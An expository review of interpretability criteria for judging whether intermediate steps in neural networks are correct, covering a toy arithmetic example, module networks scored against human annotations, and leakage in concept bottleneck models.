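# When an intermediate step in a learned system counts as correct: criteria that do not presuppose the explanation

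## What it means for an intermediate step to be correct

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of internal states. Training sets the numbers that govern those states, and no programmer specifies what each state is for. People still describe the states in ordinary words, saying that one part of a driving system "detects pedestrians" or that part of a language model "keeps track of the subject of the sentence". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal workings, use such descriptions, and so do engineers who build networks out of named parts.

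An output is often easy to judge because somebody knows the right answer, but an intermediate step needs its own standard of correctness. A standard drawn from the network itself is unlikely ever to show that the network is wrong, whether it comes from the names of the network's components, the pattern of its activity, or whichever translation makes that activity look sensible.

### Three routes to 20

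Three systems can compute the formula (a+b)×c in different ways. The Adder adds a and b, stores the sum and multiplies it by c. The Doubler stores twice the sum, multiplies it by c and halves the result. The Distributor multiplies a by c and b by c, stores both products and adds them. All three output 20 for a=2, b=3, c=4, and they agree on every other input too.

| System | What it stores midway | Stored for 2, 3, 4 | Stored for 4, 6, 2 | What remains to do |
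|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | a+b | 5 | 10 | multiply by c |
| Doubler | 2(a+b) | 10 | 20 | multiply by c, then halve |
| Distributor | a×c and b×c | 8 and 12 | 8 and 12 | add the two products |

Suppose somebody claims that each system has a middle step that computes a+b. We can't test this from correct outputs, since the systems' outputs are identical. Checking the middle step on a single input isn't enough either, because the Adder's 5 also equals c+1 and 2a+1. We need a second input to rule out those two formulas, one where the Adder stores 10 and they give 3 and 9.

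The Doubler stores 10 for a sum of 5, which is correct if the stored value is read in half-units. The choice of unit is a matter of convention, as it is when a thermometer reads in Fahrenheit. But then the criterion has to include halving among the recodings it allows, and it should specify the others.

The Distributor stores 8 and 12 both when a+b is 5 and when a+b is 10, so no rule that uses only the stored pair can recover the sum. A rule that also uses c can recover it. When c is 4, for example, the rule adds 8 and 12 and divides by 4 to get 5. But the Distributor never performs that division, so the claim "this system forms a+b" is false of it. The Distributor is still not defective, because its method is valid and its stored products are exactly what that method requires. A criterion therefore has to specify whether a system that fails it is defective or just uses a different method.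 Otherwise, unfamiliar methods will be counted as errors.

Trained networks raise the same problem. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival hypotheses about the intermediate step in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it is trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z. The model might first compute X+Y, X+Z or Y+Z and then add the third number, or it might compute the whole sum at once.

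The possible methods differ even more in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The textbook way to add 55 and 71 modulo 113 is to compute 126 and take the remainder, 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small trained network that instead turns 55 steps around a circle, then 71 more, and lands on the angle for 13. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency. A specification that required an intermediate value of 126 would reject this network for no good reason.

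Even the circle admits of two methods. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out the pair that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023. Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the point $E_a = (\cos(2\pi fa/n), \sin(2\pi fa/n))$, where n is the modulus and f the frequency. A "clock" circuit adds the angles and so gets the point for a+b. A "pizza" circuit adds the two points as vectors, and school trigonometry gives

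$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\pi f(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right).$$

The pizza circuit's middle state therefore mixes a+b with a−b, so two pairs of numbers with the same sum usually give vectors of different lengths. Zhong and colleagues proposed measures to tell the two circuits apart. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead treats both as one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors). Its evidence includes a remapping after which the pizza neurons look identical to simpler ones. These positions are compatible because they allow different recodings, and whether the circuits count as the same depends on which recodings are allowed.

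### The basic terms

Here, a *module* is any identifiable intermediate part of a learned system that people say computes something. It may be a named component, a layer, a unit (one artificial neuron) or a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many units' values). Choosing the module is already a guess, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the level of description as a hypothesis. They draw on neuroscience, where task variables remain readable from the whole population of prefrontal cortex cells even after researchers exclude the individually selective ones. Likewise, finding no single unit that detects pedestrians does not show that the system has no pedestrian detector.

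A *specification* states what value an intermediate step should have on each input, and it is written without looking inside the system. For example, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a formal model for adding three digits, in which an intermediate variable is the sum of the first two digits and the final variable adds the third. For the digits 7, 8 and 2, anyone can work out that the intermediate variable should be 15 without having seen a network.

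The *ground-truth concept* is the property of the input, defined outside the system, that the module is supposed to indicate. In arithmetic it is almost the same as the specification, but for a pedestrian detector the two differ. The concept is whether somebody in the scene is on foot, while the specification must also define whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts and what the module should output when the person is two pixels tall. A module is *correct* when it agrees with the specification under a rule for reading its output that the tester fixed, or at least limited, in advance.

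One common reading rule is a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from the system's internal activations. A successful probe shows only that the variable can be recovered from those activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe on BERT, a well-known language model, with its weights set at random. The probe predicted positive or negative sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on 300 sentences from film reviews. The random network had not learned sentiment, but its activations preserved enough information about each sentence for the probe to predict it.

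To find out whether a system relies on a state, researchers use an *intervention*, setting the state to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. Changing the Adder's 5 to 6 makes the output 24, as does changing the Doubler's 10 to 12. Changing the Distributor's 8 to 9 makes the output 21, which at c=4 corresponds to no whole-number value of a+b. If the Distributor also had a spare cell that held a+b and that no later step read, a probe would find the sum there on every input, but overwriting the cell would change nothing.

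Even when intervening on a module changes the output, this does not show what the module contributes. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (the output depends on this part) from causal role (this part performs that operation). For example, briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream. Similarly, after researchers remove one of a network's attention heads, which move information between words, later components can partly make up for the loss. Researchers may also intervene on the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind every causal claim about a network, cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that researchers can alter a direction in activation space, see the expected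 effect, and still have missed the direction on which the behaviour depends.

A concept or explanation is *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely, or uniquely up to a stated change such as renaming. Nobody can identify which of the three systems is running from outputs alone. With access to the stored values and any rescaling allowed, one can tell the Distributor from the other two, but cannot tell the Adder from the Doubler. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces failures of identifiability to two sources. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, and the remedy is to narrow the class of acceptable explanations. The other is overdetermination, where the system itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The remedy there is to test the system further, usually with more targeted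 interventions.

### Correct, faithful, useful

Correctness, a property of a module's values, differs from faithfulness, which is a property of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definition of faithfulness that most often underlies current usage, which is that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the program reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst possible case.

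Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether the step it explains is correct. Suppose a module meant to detect pedestrians responds instead to bus stops, where people tend to stand. "It responds to bus stops" is then a faithful explanation of an incorrect module. The Distributor's spare cell holds a correct a+b, yet "this system adds, then multiplies" is an unfaithful explanation of the system. Terminology in the literature blurs this distinction. For example, *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) uses "module-wise faithfulness" for something close to what correctness means here.

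Faithfulness and correctness also call for opposite kinds of evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness should exclude human-provided "gold" labels, because these labels record what the model ought to do, and an explanation must cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Testing correctness requires an external label or rule, because a module's report is correct only if it matches what the module ought to report.

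Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind earlier attempts to test whether an explanation matches the process. One of them, which they list without defending, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. The Adder and the Distributor are a counterexample, because they always give the same outputs but reach them by different steps. A method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong about at least one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, so "add, then multiply" is behaviourally faithful to all three systems. Explanatory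 faithfulness requires that the steps match as well.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the demand for matching steps into conditions that one can check statistically. The explanation is a short program h, cut into as many steps as the network t. For each step i, a function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's state into the program's vocabulary (for the Doubler, it would halve). The first condition is

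$$\Pr_{x}\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $t_{\le i}$ and $h_{\le i}$ stand for everything up to step i. On a randomly drawn input, then, the translated state should equal the program's value except with some small probability ε. A second condition compares the steps one at a time. Two more splice pieces of the program into the network and require that the final output survive. Palumbo and colleagues want the cumulative versions as well as the single-step ones because small errors can pile up over many steps.

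These conditions are demanding, but they still let the analyst choose how to divide the network into steps, which inputs to sample, and a new translation for each explanation. They also test the program against the network, so if the network's intermediate steps are wrong, a good program should reproduce the error. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies, and they argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

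Usefulness is a third property, and an explanation can have it without the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg invent an explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although none of the highlights shows what the model relied on. Usefulness also varies with the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a person who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than a person who must guarantee its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic view on which explanations are models, judged by how well they support prediction and control. That standard is much stricter than user satisfaction, because predictions can fail, but it still ranks explanations by what somebody wants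 to do with them, whereas the correctness of a module's pedestrian reports doesn't depend on who uses them.

### Three ways to argue in a circle

The oldest form of this circular reasoning relies on names. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a programmer who names the main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should call it G0034 and see whether anybody still believes that it understands. A component's name records what its designer intended, so it is circular to cite the name as evidence of what the component does. Subramanian and colleagues observed that earlier work on networks with named parts had implicitly assumed that the parts did what their names suggested. In one of their examples, a part named for finding dogs missed a dog, but the final answer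 was still right. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to whole designs, for which "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it.

A label written after training can be circular in a different way. A researcher looks at the photographs that excite a unit most, sees people on foot in them, labels the unit "pedestrians", and then cites its strong response to those same photographs as confirmation. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned that selecting among noisy measurements can invalidate an otherwise sound analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a simple example. Researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they sort the neurons by their earlier activity, and the quiet ones now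 appear to fire faster. Noise alone would produce this, because an unusually low measurement tends to be followed by a more typical one.

The remedy is to test the label on new data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats every first description of a component as a hypothesis, to be kept only if it predicts the network's behaviour. For the pedestrian unit, this means using new photographs, annotated by people who haven't seen how the unit responds to them. If the label fails and the researcher changes it to "pedestrians at crossings", the new label has to be tested on another new set of photographs. The same applies whether a person or a language model wrote the label.

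Testing on fresh data does not remove the circularity that translation introduces. Suppose a module copies a, b and c, and the rule for reading its state is "add the first two numbers". The rule returns a+b on every input, including new ones, so the module appears to compute a+b even though the rule did the addition. Given enough freedom, a reading rule can extract almost anything from a state that preserves the input. The same worry applies to alignment maps, the functions that translate a network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. To avoid this circularity, the tester has to limit what the translation itself may compute, and set that limit before seeing which one would make the claim true.

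### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each of the eight cases that follow, which range from networks with named modules to philosophical theories of representation. The questions are this reference's own way of comparing the cases and do not come from the literature as a set.

1. What fixes the target concept?
2. What fixes the way the internal state is read?
3. What result would count as failure?
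4. Could one apply the same test to a system built differently?

When the claim is that a system forms a+b, arithmetic determines the correct value for each input. The rule for reading that value from the system could be to take one stored number and multiply it by a constant that is the same for all inputs. The system fails if the reading differs from a+b on any input. This test applies to any system whose stored numbers can be inspected. Under this reading rule, the Adder, the Doubler and the Distributor with the spare cell pass, while the plain Distributor and the module that copies its inputs fail. Anyone who thinks the Distributor with the spare cell should fail wants a criterion that also requires the system to use the value, and must add an intervention to test for that.

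The last of the four questions is about independence from architecture, which requires only that one can state the standard without mentioning the system's internals. Applying the standard may still require looking inside the system. For example, a speedometer is correct if it shows 50 when the car is doing 50, whether it works by counting wheel turns or by using satellite signals. To check it, someone still has to look at the dial and know whether it shows miles or kilometres.

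It is hard to keep the reading rule independent of the explanation. "Multiply one stored number by a constant" is a narrow rule for a pocket calculator. In a network that spreads each quantity over thousands of units, a tester using it might miss a sum that a slightly richer rule would reveal. A tester who relaxes the rule for the network has to show that the module that only copies would still fail.

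A specification for an intermediate step can be independent of architecture and still depend on method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. The specification belongs to the algorithm level. It can be the same whether the Adder runs on silicon, in a trained network or on an abacus, but it will differ between the Adder and the Distributor even when both run on the same chip.

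## Named modules checked against human annotations

A neural module network answers a question by first turning it into a short program. To judge whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs, it runs

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Here `find` should mark every dog, `filter` should keep only the black ones, `count` should turn the marks into a number, and `equal` should compare the two numbers. A parser writes the program and an executor runs it. Comparing two numbers needs no training, but `find` and `filter` are trained components, and the only feedback used to train them is usually the final answer. If that answer is wrong, training adjusts all of them slightly, with no information about which one marked the wrong thing.

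This design is appealing because a person can read the program as an account of how the system reached its answer. That account is accurate only if each module performs the operation it is named for. Before 2020, researchers mostly checked this by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues instead had people annotate what each module should have returned, and scored the modules against those annotations.

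### Boxes, spans and scores

The image experiments used NLVR2, a dataset in which each item pairs two photographs with a sentence that is true or false of them. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and a module such as `find` outputs one probability per box. Experts drew the correct boxes for the modules in 536 examples. The network ran on correct ("gold") programs rather than a parser's predictions, so that parsing errors would not count against the modules.

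A hand-drawn box and a proposed box almost never coincide, so the test needs a rule for when they mark the same object. They count as a match if the area they share, divided by the area they cover together, exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of equal size fail if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

A module marks a box when it gives that box a probability above 0.5. Precision P is the share of marked boxes that align with some hand-drawn box. Recall R is the share of hand-drawn boxes that align with some marked box. The two combine into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and `find` marks four boxes: two around the same dog, one around another dog and one around a sofa. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.71. The overall score is the average F1 across examples. Even an ideal module could score at most 0.89,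 because it can only choose among the detector's boxes and the detector misses some objects.

For text they used DROP, a dataset of questions that take several steps of reasoning about a passage. Here a module spreads a total probability of one over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the correct stretches of text for 215 questions. The score is a form of cross-entropy,

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in s_i} p_j,$$

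where $s_i$ is the i-th correct stretch and $p_j$ the probability on word j. It falls as the module puts more probability on the right words, so lower is better. Single values are hard to interpret. A flawless module with three stretches to mark scores 3 log 3, or about 3.3, rather than 0, and the best possible score changes with the number of stretches.

### Right answers, wrong boxes

The network with the most flexible counting module judged 71.2% of the NLVR2 sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% that LXMERT, the vision-and-language model it was built on, reached without modules. But the modules' F1 against the human annotations was only 0.11. Over the whole set, about 7% of the boxes they marked were right. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and `count` still returned the correct answer, three.

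The counting module could do this because it received the visual features of all the boxes as well as the marks. It weighted the features by the incoming probabilities and passed the sum through further trained layers, which can learn to do some of the finding and filtering. The answer can then be right even when the marks are wrong, and the training signal no longer corrects `find`.

Subramanian and colleagues tried two counters without access to the visual features. One adds up the probabilities, so it counts three dogs correctly only if the probabilities from the earlier modules sum to about three. It also counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object even when there is none. The other counter has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes.

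A module can also do another module's work when its input words carry information from the rest of the sentence. In the phrase "red car", `find` should use only "car". But models such as LXMERT build the representation of each word from the whole sentence, so the representation of "car" may also encode "red". `find` can then mark only the red cars, which leaves `filter` with nothing to do. In one example, `find[llamas]` marked no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas in the picture was eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before computing the representation, the module marked the llamas. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, describes the same risk in an earlier module network that passed each module a summary of the question. For "red objects left of the cube", the module for "left"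 might learn to return objects that are both to the left and red.

A more direct remedy is to supervise the modules themselves. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset, GQA, using simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" for which individual objects are labeled.

| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | F1 of module outputs | F1, near misses forgiven | F1, averaged over module uses |
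|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Small trained counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| … with other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| … with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| … with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The best network is 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible counter and gets about halfway to the ceiling. The size of the improvement depends on the scoring. Both networks gain about 0.15 if a marked box that touches the target but overlaps it too little no longer counts as a mistake. The gap between them shrinks from 0.36 to 0.16 if every use of a module counts separately instead of being pooled within its example. The network with both changes comes first and the flexible counter last on all three scorings, so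 their ranking is more secure than the size of the gap.

Some of the shortfall also comes from the annotation. Annotators can't draw a neat box around water or grass, and small targets such as tongues and spots make the overlap rule harder to satisfy. But the gap between `find[dogs]`, which scored 0.71 on average, and `find[safety pin]`, which scored 0.05, may well reflect how rarely safety pins appear in training.

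On DROP, the network trained only on answers and programs had a cross-entropy of 11.2. Feedback for the modules that pick out numbers and dates improved this to 6.5, while answer quality stayed about the same (65.3 and 65.7 F1). The cross-entropy of the `find` module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although that module received no such feedback.

The choice of modules also matters. If no module picks the largest number, the program for "longest touchdown" shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to select the longest touchdown itself. A network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues call a deterioration. That score is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2, so it supports their claim only if this network also received the extra feedback. Their evidence is clearer for a module that extracts the answer directly from the passage. Removing it improved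 the cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points.

### Do correct modules recombine better?

If modules perform the operations they are named for, they should also work in new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 with longer programs than in training, with more filters per program, and with pairs of modules that had never occurred together. The networks with more correct modules did no better, and networks with the flexible counter tended to do best.

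The result on DROP was the opposite. A network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than", reached 32.3 F1 without module feedback and 78.3 with it. Module correctness may not explain all of this 46-point gain, because the feedback is also extra training data about numbers and dates, and a question about a minimum needs those numbers. On NLVR2, even the best modules were wrong so often that the benefits of correct ones may not have shown up.

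Berlot-Attwell reports a related test on CLOSURE, a set of questions that rearrange familiar operations. One module network failed on it even when researchers supplied the right programs, which suggests that its modules did not perform their named operations outside the arrangements seen in training. A redesigned network was almost perfect on all but one family of questions. Berlot-Attwell argues that the two designs differ in too many ways to tell which change helped. Rearrangement is still a useful test because it needs no annotation of intermediate outputs, though a failure doesn't identify the module at fault.

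Another way to keep `count` from doing what `find` should do is to write it as fixed code. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Berlot-Attwell also reviews, does this for most operations and trains mainly the recognition of concepts such as "red". Somebody has to write those operations by hand, and the learned concepts can be wrong even when the rule is correct.

### Modules that arrive already trained

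Several later systems drop joint training. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists VisProg and ViperGPT among the recent descendants of module networks. In both, a language model writes a program that calls pretrained vision models. Those models aren't trained on the final answer, so none of them can learn to do another's task. Any mistake must therefore be in either the program or a module's output, and *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) labels the two separately at every step.

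The main source of error seems to have shifted from the programs to the vision models. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, the paper that introduced VisProg, inspected about 100 cases per task. On GQA, faulty programs were the leading source of error and affected 16% of the cases. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and found very few faulty programs. Most errors came from the vision models. The question "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" failed because a vision model gave "no" a score of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30 when asked whether the laptop was plastic. Better language models would explain why the programs improved. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CobraVPS*, also show that code with correct logic does not always produce the right answer.

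A module can also be correct on only some of its inputs. *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models as counters on aerial photographs with known numbers of cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks. All eight models undercounted crowded views, and most did so once a view held more than about five objects. One model answered 10 for a crop with 33 vehicles. The limit depended on the size of the view and the apparent size of the objects, so the claim "this module counts vehicles" can be judged only for a stated kind of picture. GeoScope uses the measured limit to decide when to split a picture into smaller views.

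When developers train the intermediate steps, correct steps and correct answers mostly go together. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) reports that about 76% of correct reasoning paths ended in a correct answer and about 76% of flawed ones in a wrong answer. The paper infers that the steps drive the answer. They may, but a difficult picture could also cause errors in both the steps and the answer, and only an intervention on the steps would show whether they affect the answer.

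### Who chose the steps?

The great strength of the study by Subramanian and colleagues, as a test of correctness, is that its reading rule is fixed in advance. The output of `find` is defined as one probability per box, so the tester can't pick a translation that makes the module look right. Such a rule is harder to set for networks whose modules exchange unlabelled arrays of numbers. Berlot-Attwell describes how Liu and colleagues handled this in a network that outlines objects in a picture. They applied its last module, which draws the final outline, to the output of every earlier module. Most modules did roughly the job they were named for, but one only prepared data for others.

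The annotators' boxes are also independent of the network's weights, since anyone can draw boxes around dogs without having seen the network. But the list of things to box depends on the network's design, because crowd workers broke each sentence into steps and software converted those steps into the designers' set of modules. One sentence is about a brown dog with its tongue out in the right-hand photograph. The gold program finds the brown dog, finds it again to locate its tongue, and then checks that the dog is "with" the tongue. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the part that locates the extended tongue would have been enough.

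Suppose a network runs `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, but its `find` marks only black dogs. `filter` passes them all on, and the count is always right. `find` still fails when checked against the annotations, which mark every dog, although looking for black dogs directly is a sensible method. The same problem arose with the Distributor, which never formed a+b and didn't need to.

The designers' division of labour has some justification beyond their own taste, because one module has to serve in many programs. In "All the dogs are black", the same `find` supplies both counts. If it marks only black dogs, the counts always match, and the network will output "true" for every picture unless a later module compensates. But this argument justifies only steps that a system reuses. LXMERT has no `find` and no program, and it does slightly better on the task than any of the module networks. The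 annotated boxes can't show whether its intermediate steps are wrong, because nobody has proposed which part of it to compare with them.

People also disagree about which steps are right. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked two experienced programmers to grade 100 visual programs that had given correct answers. Their agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the detailed results, 77% of the programs were fully correct, but according to the abstract 33% were incorrect, and according to the introduction only 33% were correct, so the exact figure is unreliable. The researchers also generated test pictures with expected answers and used them to choose among candidate programs. With enough tests and candidates, this worked better when the test generator was not given the program.

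*Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for modules by asking a model to outline the objects that lead to its answer. It compares the outlines with human annotations for 304 examples, again with a threshold of 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a separate tool to draw its outlines, recovered 33% of the annotated intermediate objects, and a much smaller model trained on such traces recovered 66%. The test works for any system that can draw outlines, but it measures what the model reports, and a model that leaves an object out may still have relied on it. Training on traces may also improve the reporting more than the reasoning.

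Some recent work on visual reasoning still follows Subramanian and colleagues in using "faithful" for what this report calls "correct". *Journey Before Destination* (2025) calls a step visually faithful when it agrees with the image. *CodeV* (2025) counts a correctly answered example as faithful if any of the model's crops contains the object in question. Such standards bear on faithfulness in the stricter sense, since a program is a poor explanation of a network whose modules don't do the named steps. Correct steps are weaker evidence that the program is a good explanation, because `find` may mark every dog correctly while a flexible counter works out the number from the visual features instead. The adding counter can't do this, because it receives only the marks.

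## Concept predictors that pass on more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model applies the adding counter's restriction to a whole network. The concept predictor g predicts the values of human-named concepts from an input x. The label predictor f then predicts the final label from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

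The concept predictor learns directly from people's annotations of each concept. A model trained without them can give right answers from the wrong concepts, as Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Koh and colleagues' bird models, which were trained on such annotations, got about 97% of individual attributes right, compared with 91% for probes on an ordinary network. Their x-ray models graded arthritis about as accurately as a network without concepts.

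The two parts can learn separately or together. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to make the sum

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

as small as possible, where each L is a measure of error and λ sets how much the concepts count.

### How a correct value can carry a second message

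Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept in the model. The concept predictor outputs 0.95 for every bird of one species and 0.65 for every bird of the other. If anything above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept predictor is right every time. But the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.8 to tell the species apart perfectly, although wing colour does not distinguish them. If we round both values to 1, the label predictor gets the same input for every bird and is right half the time.

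This is *leakage*, meaning that a concept predictor's output carries information that the concept's true value does not. Joint training encourages it. Under the usual logarithmic measure of error, lowering the output for one species from 0.95 to 0.65 adds about 0.19 to the average concept error, while separating the species removes up to 0.69 from the label error. Raising λ mostly makes the signal smaller. Lowering the output only to 0.94 adds just 0.005 to the average concept error, and f can learn to magnify the difference between 0.95 and 0.94.

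### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They compared these models with a label predictor that received that concept's true value. The errors are in points on an arthritis scale from 0 to 3.

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
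|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For every one of the ten concepts, the jointly trained model gave a lower error than the true value. The arthritis grade itself seems to have been passing through whichever concept was available. For the tenth concept, the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the joint model 0.44, which is almost as good as using all ten. The annotations are coarse grades, so the network might instead have measured a feature such as the narrowing of a joint more finely than the radiologist recorded it, but then the benefit should depend on the concept.

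Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence an output, and found that the "wing pattern" output depended on the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, because they suspect such maps may not suit these models.

Their table suggests that sequential training mostly avoids the problem, because g is trained without the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training isn't enough to prevent it. They trained a concept predictor on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A label predictor trained afterwards on the two outputs still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

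Nothing had encouraged the concept predictor to encode whether a digit is odd or even. Its output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it preserves some of the layout of the data. For instance, a 9 would tend to lie closer to that boundary than a 0. The label predictor then uses whatever structure is there.

Another of their experiments withheld a concept that the task needed. The label was whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label, and when they differ, both labels are equally likely. The best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half) from these two concepts is therefore 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999.

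Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared "soft" models, which pass probabilities to f, with "hard" ones, which pass only yes or no. On the bird data, the soft joint model with λ = 0.01 named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in just 0.1%. For the hard model, the figures were 79.5% and 68.0%.

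The 0.1% is less bad than it sounds, because even a predictor that was right on 97% of attributes, with independent errors, would get all 112 right only about 3% of the time. The results when a person supplies the true attributes are more informative.

### Correcting the concepts by hand

Because f takes only concept values as input, a person can correct a mistaken value and rerun f. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the annotators' values. Replacing two concepts in the x-ray models cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the concepts little weight, supplying the annotators' values slightly increased the error.

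Correcting a concept prediction to its true value can make the final predictions worse. Suppose a person sees the output 0.65 for one of the black-winged birds and changes it to 1 because the wings are black. The new value is above the threshold of 0.8, so f now predicts the other species. If the person does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the corrections are true, because they erase the signal that f relied on.

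Havasi and colleagues found this pattern in their soft sequential and joint models, which still mispredicted labels after receiving every true concept. Correction did improve hard models and independently trained soft models. In the example, an independently trained f would have been trained on the value 1 for both species, so it could not have learned a threshold at 0.8. The concept predictor's output might still contain the extra information, but f would have to be retrained on that output to use it.

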